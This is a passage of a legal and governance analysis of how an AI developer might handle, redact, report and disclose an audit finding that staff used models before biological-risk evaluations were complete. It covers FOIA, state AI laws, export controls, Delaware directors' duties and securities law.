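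FOIA's Exemption 8 covers reports on the supervision of financial institutions, but FOIA has no equivalent exemption for AI developers. In *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), journalists sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for a monitor's report of more than a thousand pages on HSBC's controls against money laundering. The judge thought careful redaction could stop criminals from using the report as a guide, but he still allowed the government to withhold all of it under Exemption 8 because any release might make foreign regulators less willing to share information.

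A journalist who asked CAISI for the example report would therefore have a good chance of obtaining the account of the three early starts. The company would normally be notified first and could object, as the federal contractors did. The company could also ask CAISI to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard federal contract for joint research. The law on these agreements forbids the agency from releasing a partner's confidential commercial information and lets it withhold comparable results of its own for up to five years. But this protection uses Exemption 4's definition, so it probably wouldn't cover the early starts either.

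The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so it is subject to Britain's freedom-of-information law. That law exempts information obtained from outsiders if releasing it would be a breach of confidence serious enough in law for a court to act on. METR, as a private organization, doesn't have to answer public-records requests.

### Penalties for officials and compensation for companies

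The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Violators face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs. The act covers CAISI's staff, who are federal employees, but not METR's researchers or California's officials.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, though it can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing records unlawfully. The act also doesn't block a release that FOIA requires. If no FOIA exemption covers the three early starts, an official has legal authority to release them.

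If the government itself publishes a trade secret, the company may be entitled to compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that the data could be property. Whether publishing it would be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires payment, depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted it:

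- From 1972 to 1978, a statute guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so publishing that data could be a taking.
- Before 1972, the law had made no such promise. The Trade Secrets Act didn't count as one.
- After 1978, the law told companies in advance when the agency could use or disclose their data, so a company that submitted data anyway had accepted those terms.

The Court has since narrowed the reasoning about the last group. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers, who had to hand over part of their crop if they wanted to sell the rest.

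An AI developer that volunteers its evaluation methods would have its strongest claim if a statute promised to keep them secret. A letter from CAISI making the same promise would support a weaker claim, though breaking that promise might also be a breach of contract. Either way, the developer would receive money only after its competitors had read the methods. It would receive nothing for the three early starts, because they aren't a trade secret.

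Courts can also strike down a law that forces companies to disclose trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists. Letting developers redact trade secrets helps an AI law survive a similar legal challenge.

### Redaction and confidentiality in the AI laws

The table draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the text of SB 315 from the Illinois General Assembly. The New York column relies on two summaries, PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* for redactions and BillTrack50's for public records.

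| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What a developer may redact from published documents** | Details that it must protect for trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Sensitive details | Same as California |
| **What it must do in return** | Describe and justify each redaction as far as safety allows; keep the original for five years | Explain redactions; keep full records for five years | Same as California |
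| **Reports exempt from public-records requests** | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and protected employees' reports | Certain reports, to protect trade secrets and national security | Same as California, plus unredacted outside audit reports and the outside auditor's papers |

An internal audit report that the company volunteers isn't on California's or Illinois's list of exempt records. In Illinois, the outside auditor's notes about the internal report would be exempt if they reached the state, but the report itself might not be, because the exemption covers papers the outside auditor prepared. California has other grounds for refusing a request, including one for information officials received in confidence, but they generally require weighing the public interest in disclosure. The quarterly summary is therefore still the safer channel.

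Officials in both states can also send incident reports to the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. FOIA, rather than the state exemption, would then govern the federal copy.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement ensures adequate confidentiality. The EU's general law on access to documents still applies to the Commission's files. It protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If a company used a dangerous model too early, a journalist might well argue that there is such an interest.

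### Who checks a redaction

SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to check redactions. The attorney general could sue a developer that removed more than the law allows, and since the developer must keep the originals, the evidence should still exist. But he would first have to suspect a violation, and a redaction explained only as "trade secret" gives him little evidence of one.

Illinois is somewhat stricter. Its outside auditors can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and they audit compliance with the section that contains the redaction rule. They should therefore report any material abuse of that rule. But the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished, so nobody checks those redactions until the following year's audit at the earliest.

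Under FOIA, a judge can read the full document and decide whether the government may withhold parts of it. In the Volkswagen case, the judge reviewed the report line by line and ordered the government to release all but one sentence of the material it had withheld only under Exemption 4. The government released that sentence too during the appeal. One case can't show how often companies claim that too much is confidential, but it is a reason not to let them judge their own claims.

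Without waiting for a judge, the example company could let an evaluator such as METR compare the full report with the redacted one and publish a statement on whether the cuts hide anything important, as METR did after its visit to OpenAI. The company's head of audit should also approve every redaction. The managers responsible for a failed control can point out real secrets, but they shouldn't make the final decision about what readers learn about the failure.

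### Details that are dangerous in themselves

Some details would be dangerous to disclose even if they had no commercial value. Model weights are the simplest example, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. An audit report can describe how the company protects the weights without including them.

A vulnerability is dangerous mainly until someone fixes it. If the example report explained exactly how the access system lets staff open a model before its evaluation is finished, a malicious employee could use that explanation. A week after the repair, the same explanation might be harmless. The report should therefore set a date for reconsidering whether to withhold each such passage.

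Evaluation results can stay dangerous for years. A statement that the model scored above the threshold is of little use to an attacker, but a transcript in which the model corrects a faulty plan for growing a pathogen could be useful long afterward. Testers' notes on how they got around the model's refusals may describe methods that also work on other models.

FOIA has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of the Puget Sound area had asked for maps showing how far explosions at a naval depot might reach. The Navy feared the maps would help attackers and withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the exemption didn't cover the maps, however dangerous their release might be, and pointed to other tools such as classification. If CAISI held an unclassified transcript about pathogens,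 it could withhold the transcript only under an exemption that covers it. Exemption 4 might apply if the transcript counts as commercial, but it is better to avoid having to rely on that.

### Classified thresholds

Under the June 2026 executive order on early government access to AI models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) adds that the director must consult other security officials. The NSA's thresholds may well be at least partly classified.

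Government classification generally applies to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The company's own biological test score doesn't become classified just because it is alarming. But if officials gave the company a classified threshold and the auditors recorded that a model exceeded it, that statement could be classified even though a company employee wrote it. Nuclear weapon design is a special case because federal law restricts information about it even if the information comes from a private source.

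The audit unit may then have trouble informing its own board. Neither directors nor METR researchers could read the classified passage without security clearances. The auditors should also assess each model against the company's own published threshold, so they can report the failure without mentioning the government's number. They should keep any classified comparison in a separate document on an approved system.

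### Sending technical details to foreign readers

Most of the example finding can go abroad without an export license. The Commerce Department's export rules cover certain goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A detailed method for producing a listed pathogen or toxin could count as technology, but a sentence saying that three evaluations finished late doesn't. Separate State Department rules cover technical data about weapons.

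Before sending such a method to the UK AI Security Institute, the company would have to check which rules cover the information and whether sending it to Britain requires a license. Controls are often lighter for close allies, and one exception covers some official use by cooperating governments, but some documents may still need a license. Information the company has lawfully published usually falls outside the Commerce Department's rules.

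The company may need an export license even if nothing leaves California. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has protected status, such as asylum. This "deemed export" rule applies to a visiting British official, a Canadian researcher at METR and a French engineer on the company's own audit team. The penalties are much harsher than for leaking a trade secret, with up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation.

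The export rules for AI models themselves have been unstable. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Its action against Anthropic's models lasted from June 12 to July 1, 2026. The department can require a single company to get a license by notifying it, without writing a general rule, so a developer can't rely only on the published lists.

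The Anthropic case concerned access to whole models, not safety reports, so it is weak evidence that a British institute can't receive an audit summary. But a developer planning to give foreign evaluators access to a powerful model should ask the department first. For a report, removing the controlled details is usually simpler.

### Dividing the report into tiers

The company can avoid most of these problems by preparing the report in three tiers:

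- **The open summary** describes the failure, its seriousness and the response. The company assumes that anyone may read it.
- **The confidential report** goes to named outside bodies under a written promise of secrecy. It contains enough detail for an expert to judge whether the company's explanation makes sense.
- **The reading-room file** stays on company premises. Approved experts can read it there but can't take copies.

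The HSBC case shows how the first two can work together. The Justice Department kept the monitor's report confidential but summarized some of its conclusions in public court filings. The public learned from the filings, without seeing the thousand-page report, that some senior managers had pushed back against adverse internal audit findings and made a final audit report more favorable.

The reading-room file should also fall outside FOIA, which covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that research data kept by a private group weren't agency records, even though the government had paid for the research and had a right to see the data. The same reasoning should apply to a file that CAISI's experts read at the company and leave there, but any notes they take back to the office would probably be agency records.

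A reading room makes it hard for experts to repeat an analysis or ask a colleague to check it. The company also keeps control of the file after they leave. The company could give CAISI a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the file without disclosing its contents.

This is how the example finding could be divided:

| Content | Where it belongs | Reason |
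|---|---|---|
| Staff used 3 of 12 models before the biological-risk evaluation was complete, contrary to the framework | Open summary | Neither a trade secret nor useful to an attacker |
| One of the 3 models scored above the threshold | Open summary | Readers need it to judge how serious the lapse was |
| Model names, how early each was used, and who approved it | Confidential report | May reveal product plans or identify staff |
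| Exact score and the subjects in which the model did best | Confidential report | Useful to experts, but could guide misuse |
| How the access system failed | Confidential report; open summary after the repair | Someone could exploit the weakness until then |
| Test questions, the model's answers and testers' techniques | Reading-room file | May be both trade secrets and dangerous |
| Comparison with a classified threshold | Separate classified document | Only people with clearance may read it |
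| Model weights | None | The finding doesn't depend on them |

Some of these choices are debatable. A cautious company might leave the high score out of the open summary until it has restricted access to the model, because thieves could learn from the score that the model is worth stealing. That is a reason for a short delay, but if the company never publishes the score, readers will think the lapse was mostly about paperwork.

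### When redaction makes a report useless

Suppose the company skips the tiers and blacks out the full report instead, using the grounds in SB 53:

> Staff began using [trade secret] models before the [public safety] evaluation was complete. [Public safety.] The access system [cybersecurity]. We recommend that it [cybersecurity].

Someone could defend each cut separately, since the number of models might hint at the company's research plans and the type of evaluation might hint at a dangerous ability. But a reader can no longer tell how many models went into use early, whether the missing evaluation concerned biological weapons or something minor, or whether the company has fixed anything. HSBC's monitor similarly thought it possible to redact his report safely, but warned that the result would lack "critical context" and wouldn't be fully comprehensible.

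It is usually better to replace a sensitive detail with a less precise statement than to delete the sentence:

> Staff began using 3 of 12 models before the biological-risk evaluation was complete, contrary to the published framework. One of the 3 later scored above the risk threshold. [Exact score withheld: public safety.] The access system did not prevent this. [Technical description withheld until the repair is complete: cybersecurity.]

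This version protects nearly everything that the blacked-out one does. A safety institute could read it and know which details to ask for.

Heavy redaction can also create a legal problem. Suppose the company said in its transparency report on the high-scoring model that it had completed its biological evaluations, but blacked out the fact that one finished only after staff had started using the model. The remaining words would be true, but they could still mislead readers about whether the company had followed its framework, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about that. The redaction clause lets a developer withhold secrets, but it doesn't clearly excuse a misleading sentence left in the report.

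## Taking the decision to report through the board

Once the company has divided the audit report into tiers, it knows what it could safely send, but the board still has to decide whether to send it. A director who opposes sending it may argue that the law forbids the board from volunteering the finding, because directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and disclosure would cost both money.

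That argument is wrong under Delaware law. An informed board is free to report the finding, and its duties restrict it far more if it wants to ignore the finding. Directors' duties depend on the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are, and the developer in this example is a Delaware corporation based in California, like Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company.

### Why an informed decision to report is hard to attack

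Delaware directors owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves, and a duty of care, which means informing themselves properly before they decide. The Delaware Court of Chancery hears lawsuits over these duties. One of its judges, Will (2026), stresses in *Back to Basics* that the duty of care is about process, not results. Under the business judgment rule, the court presumes that directors have met both duties. Unless a shareholder gives it reason to doubt that they were loyal and informed, the court won't ask whether their decision was wise.

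Suppose the board reads the example report, questions the head of audit, takes legal advice and votes to send the confidential version to CAISI. The disclosure becomes public, the share price falls, and a shareholder sues the directors. The business judgment rule would probably defeat the claim. Most large Delaware companies also have a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness if they acted in good faith.

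The shareholder would also have trouble getting into court, because a claim that directors harmed the company belongs to the company. To bring it on the company's behalf, in a "derivative" suit, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors couldn't judge that request fairly.

The reluctant director does have one good point. Will says that directors may treat the interests of the public or employees as a means to shareholder value, but not as an end. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Court of Chancery struck down a takeover defense at the classified-ads site Craigslist, whose directors had adopted it to preserve the site's community-minded culture and not to benefit shareholders. A minute like this would therefore invite trouble:

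> The committee will report the finding because the public deserves to know, although it expects this to harm shareholders.

Directors can nearly always say, and mean, that reporting benefits the company. CAISI's experts may notice that the planned repair is inadequate. The lapse may come out anyway, for example through the Illinois audit, and regulators will probably trust the company more if it came forward first. An attack traced to the company's model could also ruin the company. If the directors honestly believed in these benefits, the court won't weigh them against the fall in the share price.

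The business judgment rule protects directors much less when they have a personal stake in the outcome, which makes withholding the finding the riskier vote. Directors who approved the early use, or whose bonuses depend on the model's launch, gain from keeping the finding quiet, while few directors gain from exposing a failure that happened during their tenure. Directors with such a stake should leave the vote to the others.

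### What directors must do with a safety warning

Directors' modern duty to oversee a company's compliance comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had pleaded guilty in a case about payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. The Court of Chancery thought the shareholders' case against the directors was weak, and approved a settlement that gave the shareholders new compliance procedures but no money.

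The court also said that a board must make sure the company has systems that give the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance (Delaware Business Court Insider, 2023). Directors can breach this duty by never trying to set up such a system, or by consciously ignoring warnings ("red flags") that reach them. In both cases the shareholder must prove bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they weren't doing their job.

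Few such claims survived an early challenge until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had recalled all its products after a listeria outbreak linked to three deaths. Managers had received warnings, but *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (Spivey, Phillips and Pryor, 2019) notes that the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them. No board committee dealt with food safety, and management had no schedule for reporting on it.

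The court let the lawsuit proceed. Blue Bell's directors had pointed to regular government inspections of its plants, but according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that complying with regulations doesn't show that the board itself monitored safety. A court could reject the same defense from the directors of an AI developer that had met every SB 53 deadline.

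*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) sets out the following allegations by shareholders who sued Boeing's directors. The company's internal audit unit concentrated on production and financial risks and did not address airplane safety. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but it had no link to the directors. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The chief executive first wrote to the directors about the crash a week later, assuring them that the plane was safe, and their first call about it was optional. In February 2019, a month before a second MAX crashed, the directors resolved to delay any investigation at least until the regulators had finished theirs.

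Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both grounds, that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety and that it had ignored the first crash. JD Supra reported that the case later settled for $237.5 million. A court would probably see controls on catastrophic risk as equally central to an AI developer, since the law regulates them and one disaster could end the business. A unit that tests those controls gives the developer's board the kind of monitoring system that Boeing's board lacked, and the directors can then no longer claim ignorance of what the unit reports to them.

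Executives have a similar duty. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers must address red flags in their own areas or report them upward. The shareholders had accused the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. An officer who receives credible evidence that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it because it concerns another department. In the example, a chief scientist who learned that another team was skipping evaluations would have to tell someone above her.

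The McDonald's claims failed in the end. The directors had responded to the warnings, and the shareholders' criticism of that response did not show bad faith, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*. Because the directors no longer faced liability, the shareholders couldn't bypass them to sue Fairhurst, as Laster (2023) explained in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*. A board that responds promptly to the example finding is therefore fairly safe, even if its first repair doesn't work.

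Delaware law doesn't allow directors to let staff keep using models early and pay the fines, even though a few weeks' head start with a powerful model could be worth far more than the $1 million fine per violation. In 2010, an explosion killed 29 people at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a coal company with criminal convictions for safety violations. In a 2011 ruling on the company, Judge Leo Strine wrote that directors can't be loyal to a company while knowingly causing it to break the law for profit.

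Strine assessed whether the shareholders' claims were likely to survive an early challenge. He did not find anyone liable, and he allowed the sale of Massey to go ahead. That sale ended the shareholders' right to pursue the company's claims, and the court dismissed the case in 2017, according to Justia's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017). But the principle did not depend on the outcome, and it applies to the example. Once the board knows that early use breaks SB 53, it must try to stop it. It also can't leave a biological score out of the quarterly summary on the grounds that the fine would be small.

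These duties require executives to pass a warning to the board and the board to act on it, but they don't require the board to report a breach to an outside body when no other law does.

They are also hard to enforce. None of these lawsuits ended with a judgment against directors after a trial. Will complains, in a speech rather than a ruling, that oversight claims have become a way to blame directors whenever something bad happens to a company. This suggests that at least some of the court's judges may be less receptive to shareholders in future.

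### The risks that do deter directors

A written finding is dated evidence of what the directors knew. If they read that a model above the risk threshold went into use early, do nothing, and someone later uses the model in an attack, plaintiffs could use the report against them. Some boards may therefore prefer not to have the audit, although under *Marchand* and *Boeing* directors can also be liable for not knowing. Directors are better protected if they read the finding and act on it.

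Shareholders may be able to obtain the report before they sue. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder used it to gather evidence for his case, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. Boeing handed over more than 44,100 documents (over 630,000 pages) under the same statute. Vice Chancellor Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that any evidence helpful to the directors but missing from those documents didn't exist.

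Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders now generally get only a fixed list of formal records, including board and committee minutes and the materials given to directors in connection with their actions. The list usually excludes executives' emails and auditors' working papers. To get more, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. The company can also impose reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses the records it provides.

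The example report would probably still be on the list, because the board would use it to decide what to do. If the directors only "noted" the report, the company could argue that it was not on the list because they had taken no action. But that would leave a very bad record, because the minutes would show that the directors had received a safety warning and done nothing.

The lawyers' separate memo is safer, but a court may still order its disclosure. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court let a pension fund see some of Walmart's privileged documents about bribery allegations in Mexico because the fund had shown good cause.

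The shareholder's right to the report comes from the board's use of it, whether or not the company reports the finding. Sending a copy to CAISI mainly adds the risk that someone will learn of the report and ask for it.

Directors also owe the company confidentiality, as part of their duty of loyalty. The board can vote to release a document, but a director generally can't release it alone. A director who loses the vote can have her dissent recorded, ask for independent advice or resign. If she emails the report to CAISI, she may breach her duty unless a whistleblower law protects her.

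### Companies with a public purpose

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's public benefit purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

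The board of such a company may report a finding to protect the public even if it expects shareholders to lose by it, provided it has weighed that loss. A reluctant director's one good argument, that shareholders would lose, is therefore not enough to rule out reporting.

The board may also decide not to report. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the company's legal form permits directors to balance the public interest against shareholder value but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. Under Delaware's statute, only shareholders can sue over that balance, so someone injured with a model's help could not. At a listed company, those who sue must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many pension funds could meet that test at a company of Anthropic's size, but they would probably lose, because the court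 must accept an informed, disinterested decision unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

Who chooses the directors therefore matters more than the duty to balance. Fortune described Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. The co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust could replace directors who buried safety findings, but electing directors does not itself let it decide what happens to a particular finding. That power has no end date, though it can be amended. Before the filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust arrangement.

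OpenAI's directors have less freedom on paper. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings set out the terms of the company's October 2025 restructuring in her statement of no objection. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors, who must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. If reporting a finding counts as a safety issue, a director can't oppose it on the grounds that it would lower the share price.

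The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms, so the public has officials who can press OpenAI to keep them. Anthropic's balance depends on its shareholders and its trust. But OpenAI's terms could change too. If OpenAI's structure makes a public offering difficult, a critic quoted in Fortune wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask to modify the agreement.

### A procedure for the board

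Boeing's directors took more than a month to put a fatal crash on their formal agenda, so an AI developer should set deadlines before it has a finding to discuss. Delaware law doesn't prescribe any. These are reasonable for a serious finding, though a shorter reporting deadline in another law overrides them:

1. On the first day, the head of audit sends the finding to the chair of the responsible board committee, the general counsel and the managers who run the control. At a signatory of the White House accord, this would be the accord's board committee. The chief executive gets a copy but can't delay or edit it.
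2. Within 24 hours, the lawyers check whether a reporting deadline is running, and the chair decides whether to ask for an immediate halt to any use of a model.
3. Within 14 days, management responds in writing. It accepts or disputes each fact, names the person responsible for the repair and gives a completion date. A late response doesn't postpone the next step.
4. Within 30 days, directors with no stake in the matter question the head of audit without management present. They vote on the repair and on outside reporting, and ask the lawyers whether investors must be told.
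5. After the repair, the auditors test it and report the result to the committee.

The board should also agree in advance on what leads to an outside report, while nobody knows whose project a finding will embarrass. The committee should report if:

- a law, an official demand or a contract requires it;
- staff used or released a model above the company's risk threshold without first completing a check that the framework promised;
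- management missed the repair date for a serious finding, or pressed the auditors to change their facts.

The committee can report other findings if it sees a good reason. Because directors can't sign away their duty to judge each case, the committee should be able to override the last two triggers, but only by a recorded vote with reasons.

The example finding meets the second trigger because one of the three models scored above the threshold. The chair would have the company restrict access to that model on the first day. The lawyers would probably advise that its score belongs in the next quarterly summary to California, and that the company may add the dates. Management might accept the facts and promise to repair the access system within a month.

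The committee's minutes could then read:

> The committee received the audit report on three models that staff used before biological-risk evaluations were complete. It questioned the head of audit without management present and took legal advice, which the secretary has filed separately. Management will block early access by June 30, and the auditors will test the block in July. The committee resolved to describe the lapses in the next quarterly summary to California and to send CAISI the confidential report under a written promise of secrecy. It expects outside review to make another lapse less likely and to preserve regulators' and customers' trust, and believes these benefits outweigh the likely cost to the company.

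A shareholder could read these minutes without learning what the lawyers advised. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommends documenting oversight in a form the company can produce under Section 220. The minutes also give the directors a business reason for reporting and evidence that they asked questions and set a date for the repair.

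If the auditors had found only the two models with unremarkable scores, none of the triggers would apply at first. The committee could reasonably order the repair and send nothing to CAISI, but it would have to reconsider if staff could still open a model early after June 30.

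## Checking what securities law requires and forbids

In the example minutes, the board committee resolves to tell California and CAISI about the three early starts. It also has to ask its lawyers whether the company must tell investors. US law does not require a company to tell investors about a finding just because it is serious enough to report to a regulator, though the company may have to tell them for another reason.

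### When a company may stay silent

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about material facts and statements that mislead because they omit a material fact. It doesn't forbid silence, as the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulfur fuel oil that a new international rule would soon bar most ships from burning. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public filings. When it later announced a drop in its storage business, its share price fell by about 41%.

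An investor sued, arguing that an SEC regulation had required Macquarie to describe the threat. The Court held that private investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a "pure omission", even if a regulation called for the information. They can sue over a half-truth. In Justice Sotomayor's example, a child who ate a whole cake commits a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert.

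In practice, a company has to speak, or stop trading, in these cases:

- An SEC form calls for the information. An annual report, for example, must cover trends that management knows about and that are reasonably likely to affect results materially. It must also cover significant lawsuits, including any that the company knows a government authority is planning. The SEC can punish an omission even where investors can't sue.
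- Something the company has said, or is about to say, would mislead investors without it.
- The company or its insiders want to buy or sell its shares while they know about it. They must disclose it first or not trade. This applies to share buybacks too.
- A stock exchange's rules call for it. Nasdaq tells its companies to publish material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, though it tolerates a delay if early publication would harm the company and the information stays confidential. Investors generally can't sue over a breach, but Nasdaq can halt trading in the shares.

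A report to a regulator can make one of these cases more likely. If the California attorney general reads about the lapses and replies that he plans to sue, the company has to consider describing the planned lawsuit in its next annual report. Under accounting rules, a company needn't mention a legal claim that nobody has shown awareness of, unless someone will probably raise it and might win. Once the attorney general knows about the lapses, the company may lose that exemption. The maximum penalty he could seek, about $3 million, would matter little to investors in a large company, but they would care about a threat to take the model off the market.

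### What makes a fact material

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For an omitted fact to be material, disclosing it would have to significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, covering anything a shareholder *might* find important, because it would lead companies afraid of lawsuits to bury useful facts under trivial ones.

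In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, and then agreed to one. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability balanced against the size of its effect on the company.

The Court has refused to set a numerical cutoff for materiality. Matrixx, which got about 70% of its sales from a cold remedy called Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant, but in 2011 the Court held that they could be material anyway. An AI developer therefore can't dismiss three lapses as immaterial just because the auditors looked at only 12 models.

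Some evidence suggests that investors care about safety controls. Before Anthropic went public, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to check the filing for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. A plaintiff would certainly quote this advice, although it doesn't prove that any particular finding is material.

### A 10% chance of losing $4 billion

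Suppose the example developer has annual revenue of $20 billion. Its finance staff estimate a 10% chance that the government will make it withdraw the high-scoring model because of the lapse, at a cost of $4 billion. The expected cost is

0.10 × $4 billion = $400 million,

or 2% of revenue. Accountants often use 5% as a first screen for materiality, so someone will suggest that the finding doesn't matter. But the SEC's staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, even for errors in financial statements. A small error can matter if it hides an unlawful transaction, for example.

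The average also hides how bad the outcome could be. These three risks have the same expected cost:

| Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 million | $400 million | 2% |
| 10% | $4 billion | $400 million | 20% |
| 1% | $40 billion | $400 million | 200% |

The first is an ordinary expense, while the last could bankrupt the company. Revenue may also be the wrong measure. If the developer makes $1 billion a year in profit, a withdrawal would cost it four years' profit.

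The finding's effect on the expected cost also depends on what investors already believe. They know that a government can force a withdrawal, because the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to make one in June 2026, and Fortune's *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (2026) appeared within days. If they already assume a 6% chance of a withdrawal, the finding raises that by four percentage points and adds $160 million to the expected cost. If they assume almost no chance because the company advertises strict evaluations, the finding adds nearly the full $400 million.

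The 10% is a guess, because nobody has enough experience of AI withdrawals to choose confidently between 3% and 30%. The expected cost would be $120 million at 3% and $1.2 billion at 30%.

On these numbers, the company should treat the finding as material. Most investors would want to know about a one-in-ten chance of losing a fifth of a year's revenue, especially if the loss came from a broken safety promise. People who know about the finding therefore can't trade the shares, and the company has to check every related statement, but materiality alone doesn't require it to publish the finding at once.

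### How an audit makes other statements misleading

Suppose the company's annual report contains these two sentences:

> We complete a biological-risk evaluation before using any new model internally.

> If our staff failed to follow our safety framework, our business could suffer.

The audit shows that the first statement is false. The second is a risk factor, a warning that companies must give investors about what could go wrong. It is literally true, but it presents the failure as a possibility when it has already happened.

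The Ninth Circuit found a similar problem in *In re Alphabet* (2021). Google had discovered a software fault that exposed private data from its Google+ social network for three years. According to the complaint, an internal memo warned that disclosure would immediately attract regulators, and senior executives decided not to disclose the fault. Alphabet, Google's parent, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. The court let the shareholders' claims based on those reports proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

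The same court ruled similarly in 2023 on Facebook's warnings about misuse of users' data. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding it. Some other courts treat risk factors as statements only about the future, so a developer sued in California faces a stricter rule than it might elsewhere.

The company could avoid the problem by rewriting the warning:

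> In 2026, our staff used three models before completing evaluations that our safety framework requires. Similar failures could harm our business.

A published framework can mislead investors even if the company wrote it for regulators. The software company SolarWinds posted a statement on its website describing security practices such as strong passwords and limits on access. After hackers broke into its software, the SEC sued, alleging that internal documents contradicted the statement. In 2024 a federal judge in New York let the fraud claim over the statement go ahead and dismissed most of the rest, including the claims about SolarWinds' risk factors. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud, but the ruling suggests that a company publishing a detailed framework could face a similar claim.

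Under securities law, it makes no difference whether a developer's safety document was legally required. Anthropic says it uses one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and describes another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. California can penalize a developer for violating the first kind, but investors could rely on a false statement in either.

The company would have some defenses. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague statements such as "we take safety seriously". In 2017 the Ninth Circuit also rejected a claim based on Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken, because such a code describes how people ought to behave. A promise that the company *will* finish its evaluations is a little like such a code, but "we complete our evaluations" is a claim about what the company does. Under Rule 10b-5, investors must also show that the company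 knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. That is hard to show for statements made before the audit, but much easier if an executive repeats the statement after reading the finding.

Courts disagree about whether a company must update an old statement that was true when made. Correcting the framework's web page promptly is safer than arguing later about its date.

### Whether the company can tell a regulator first

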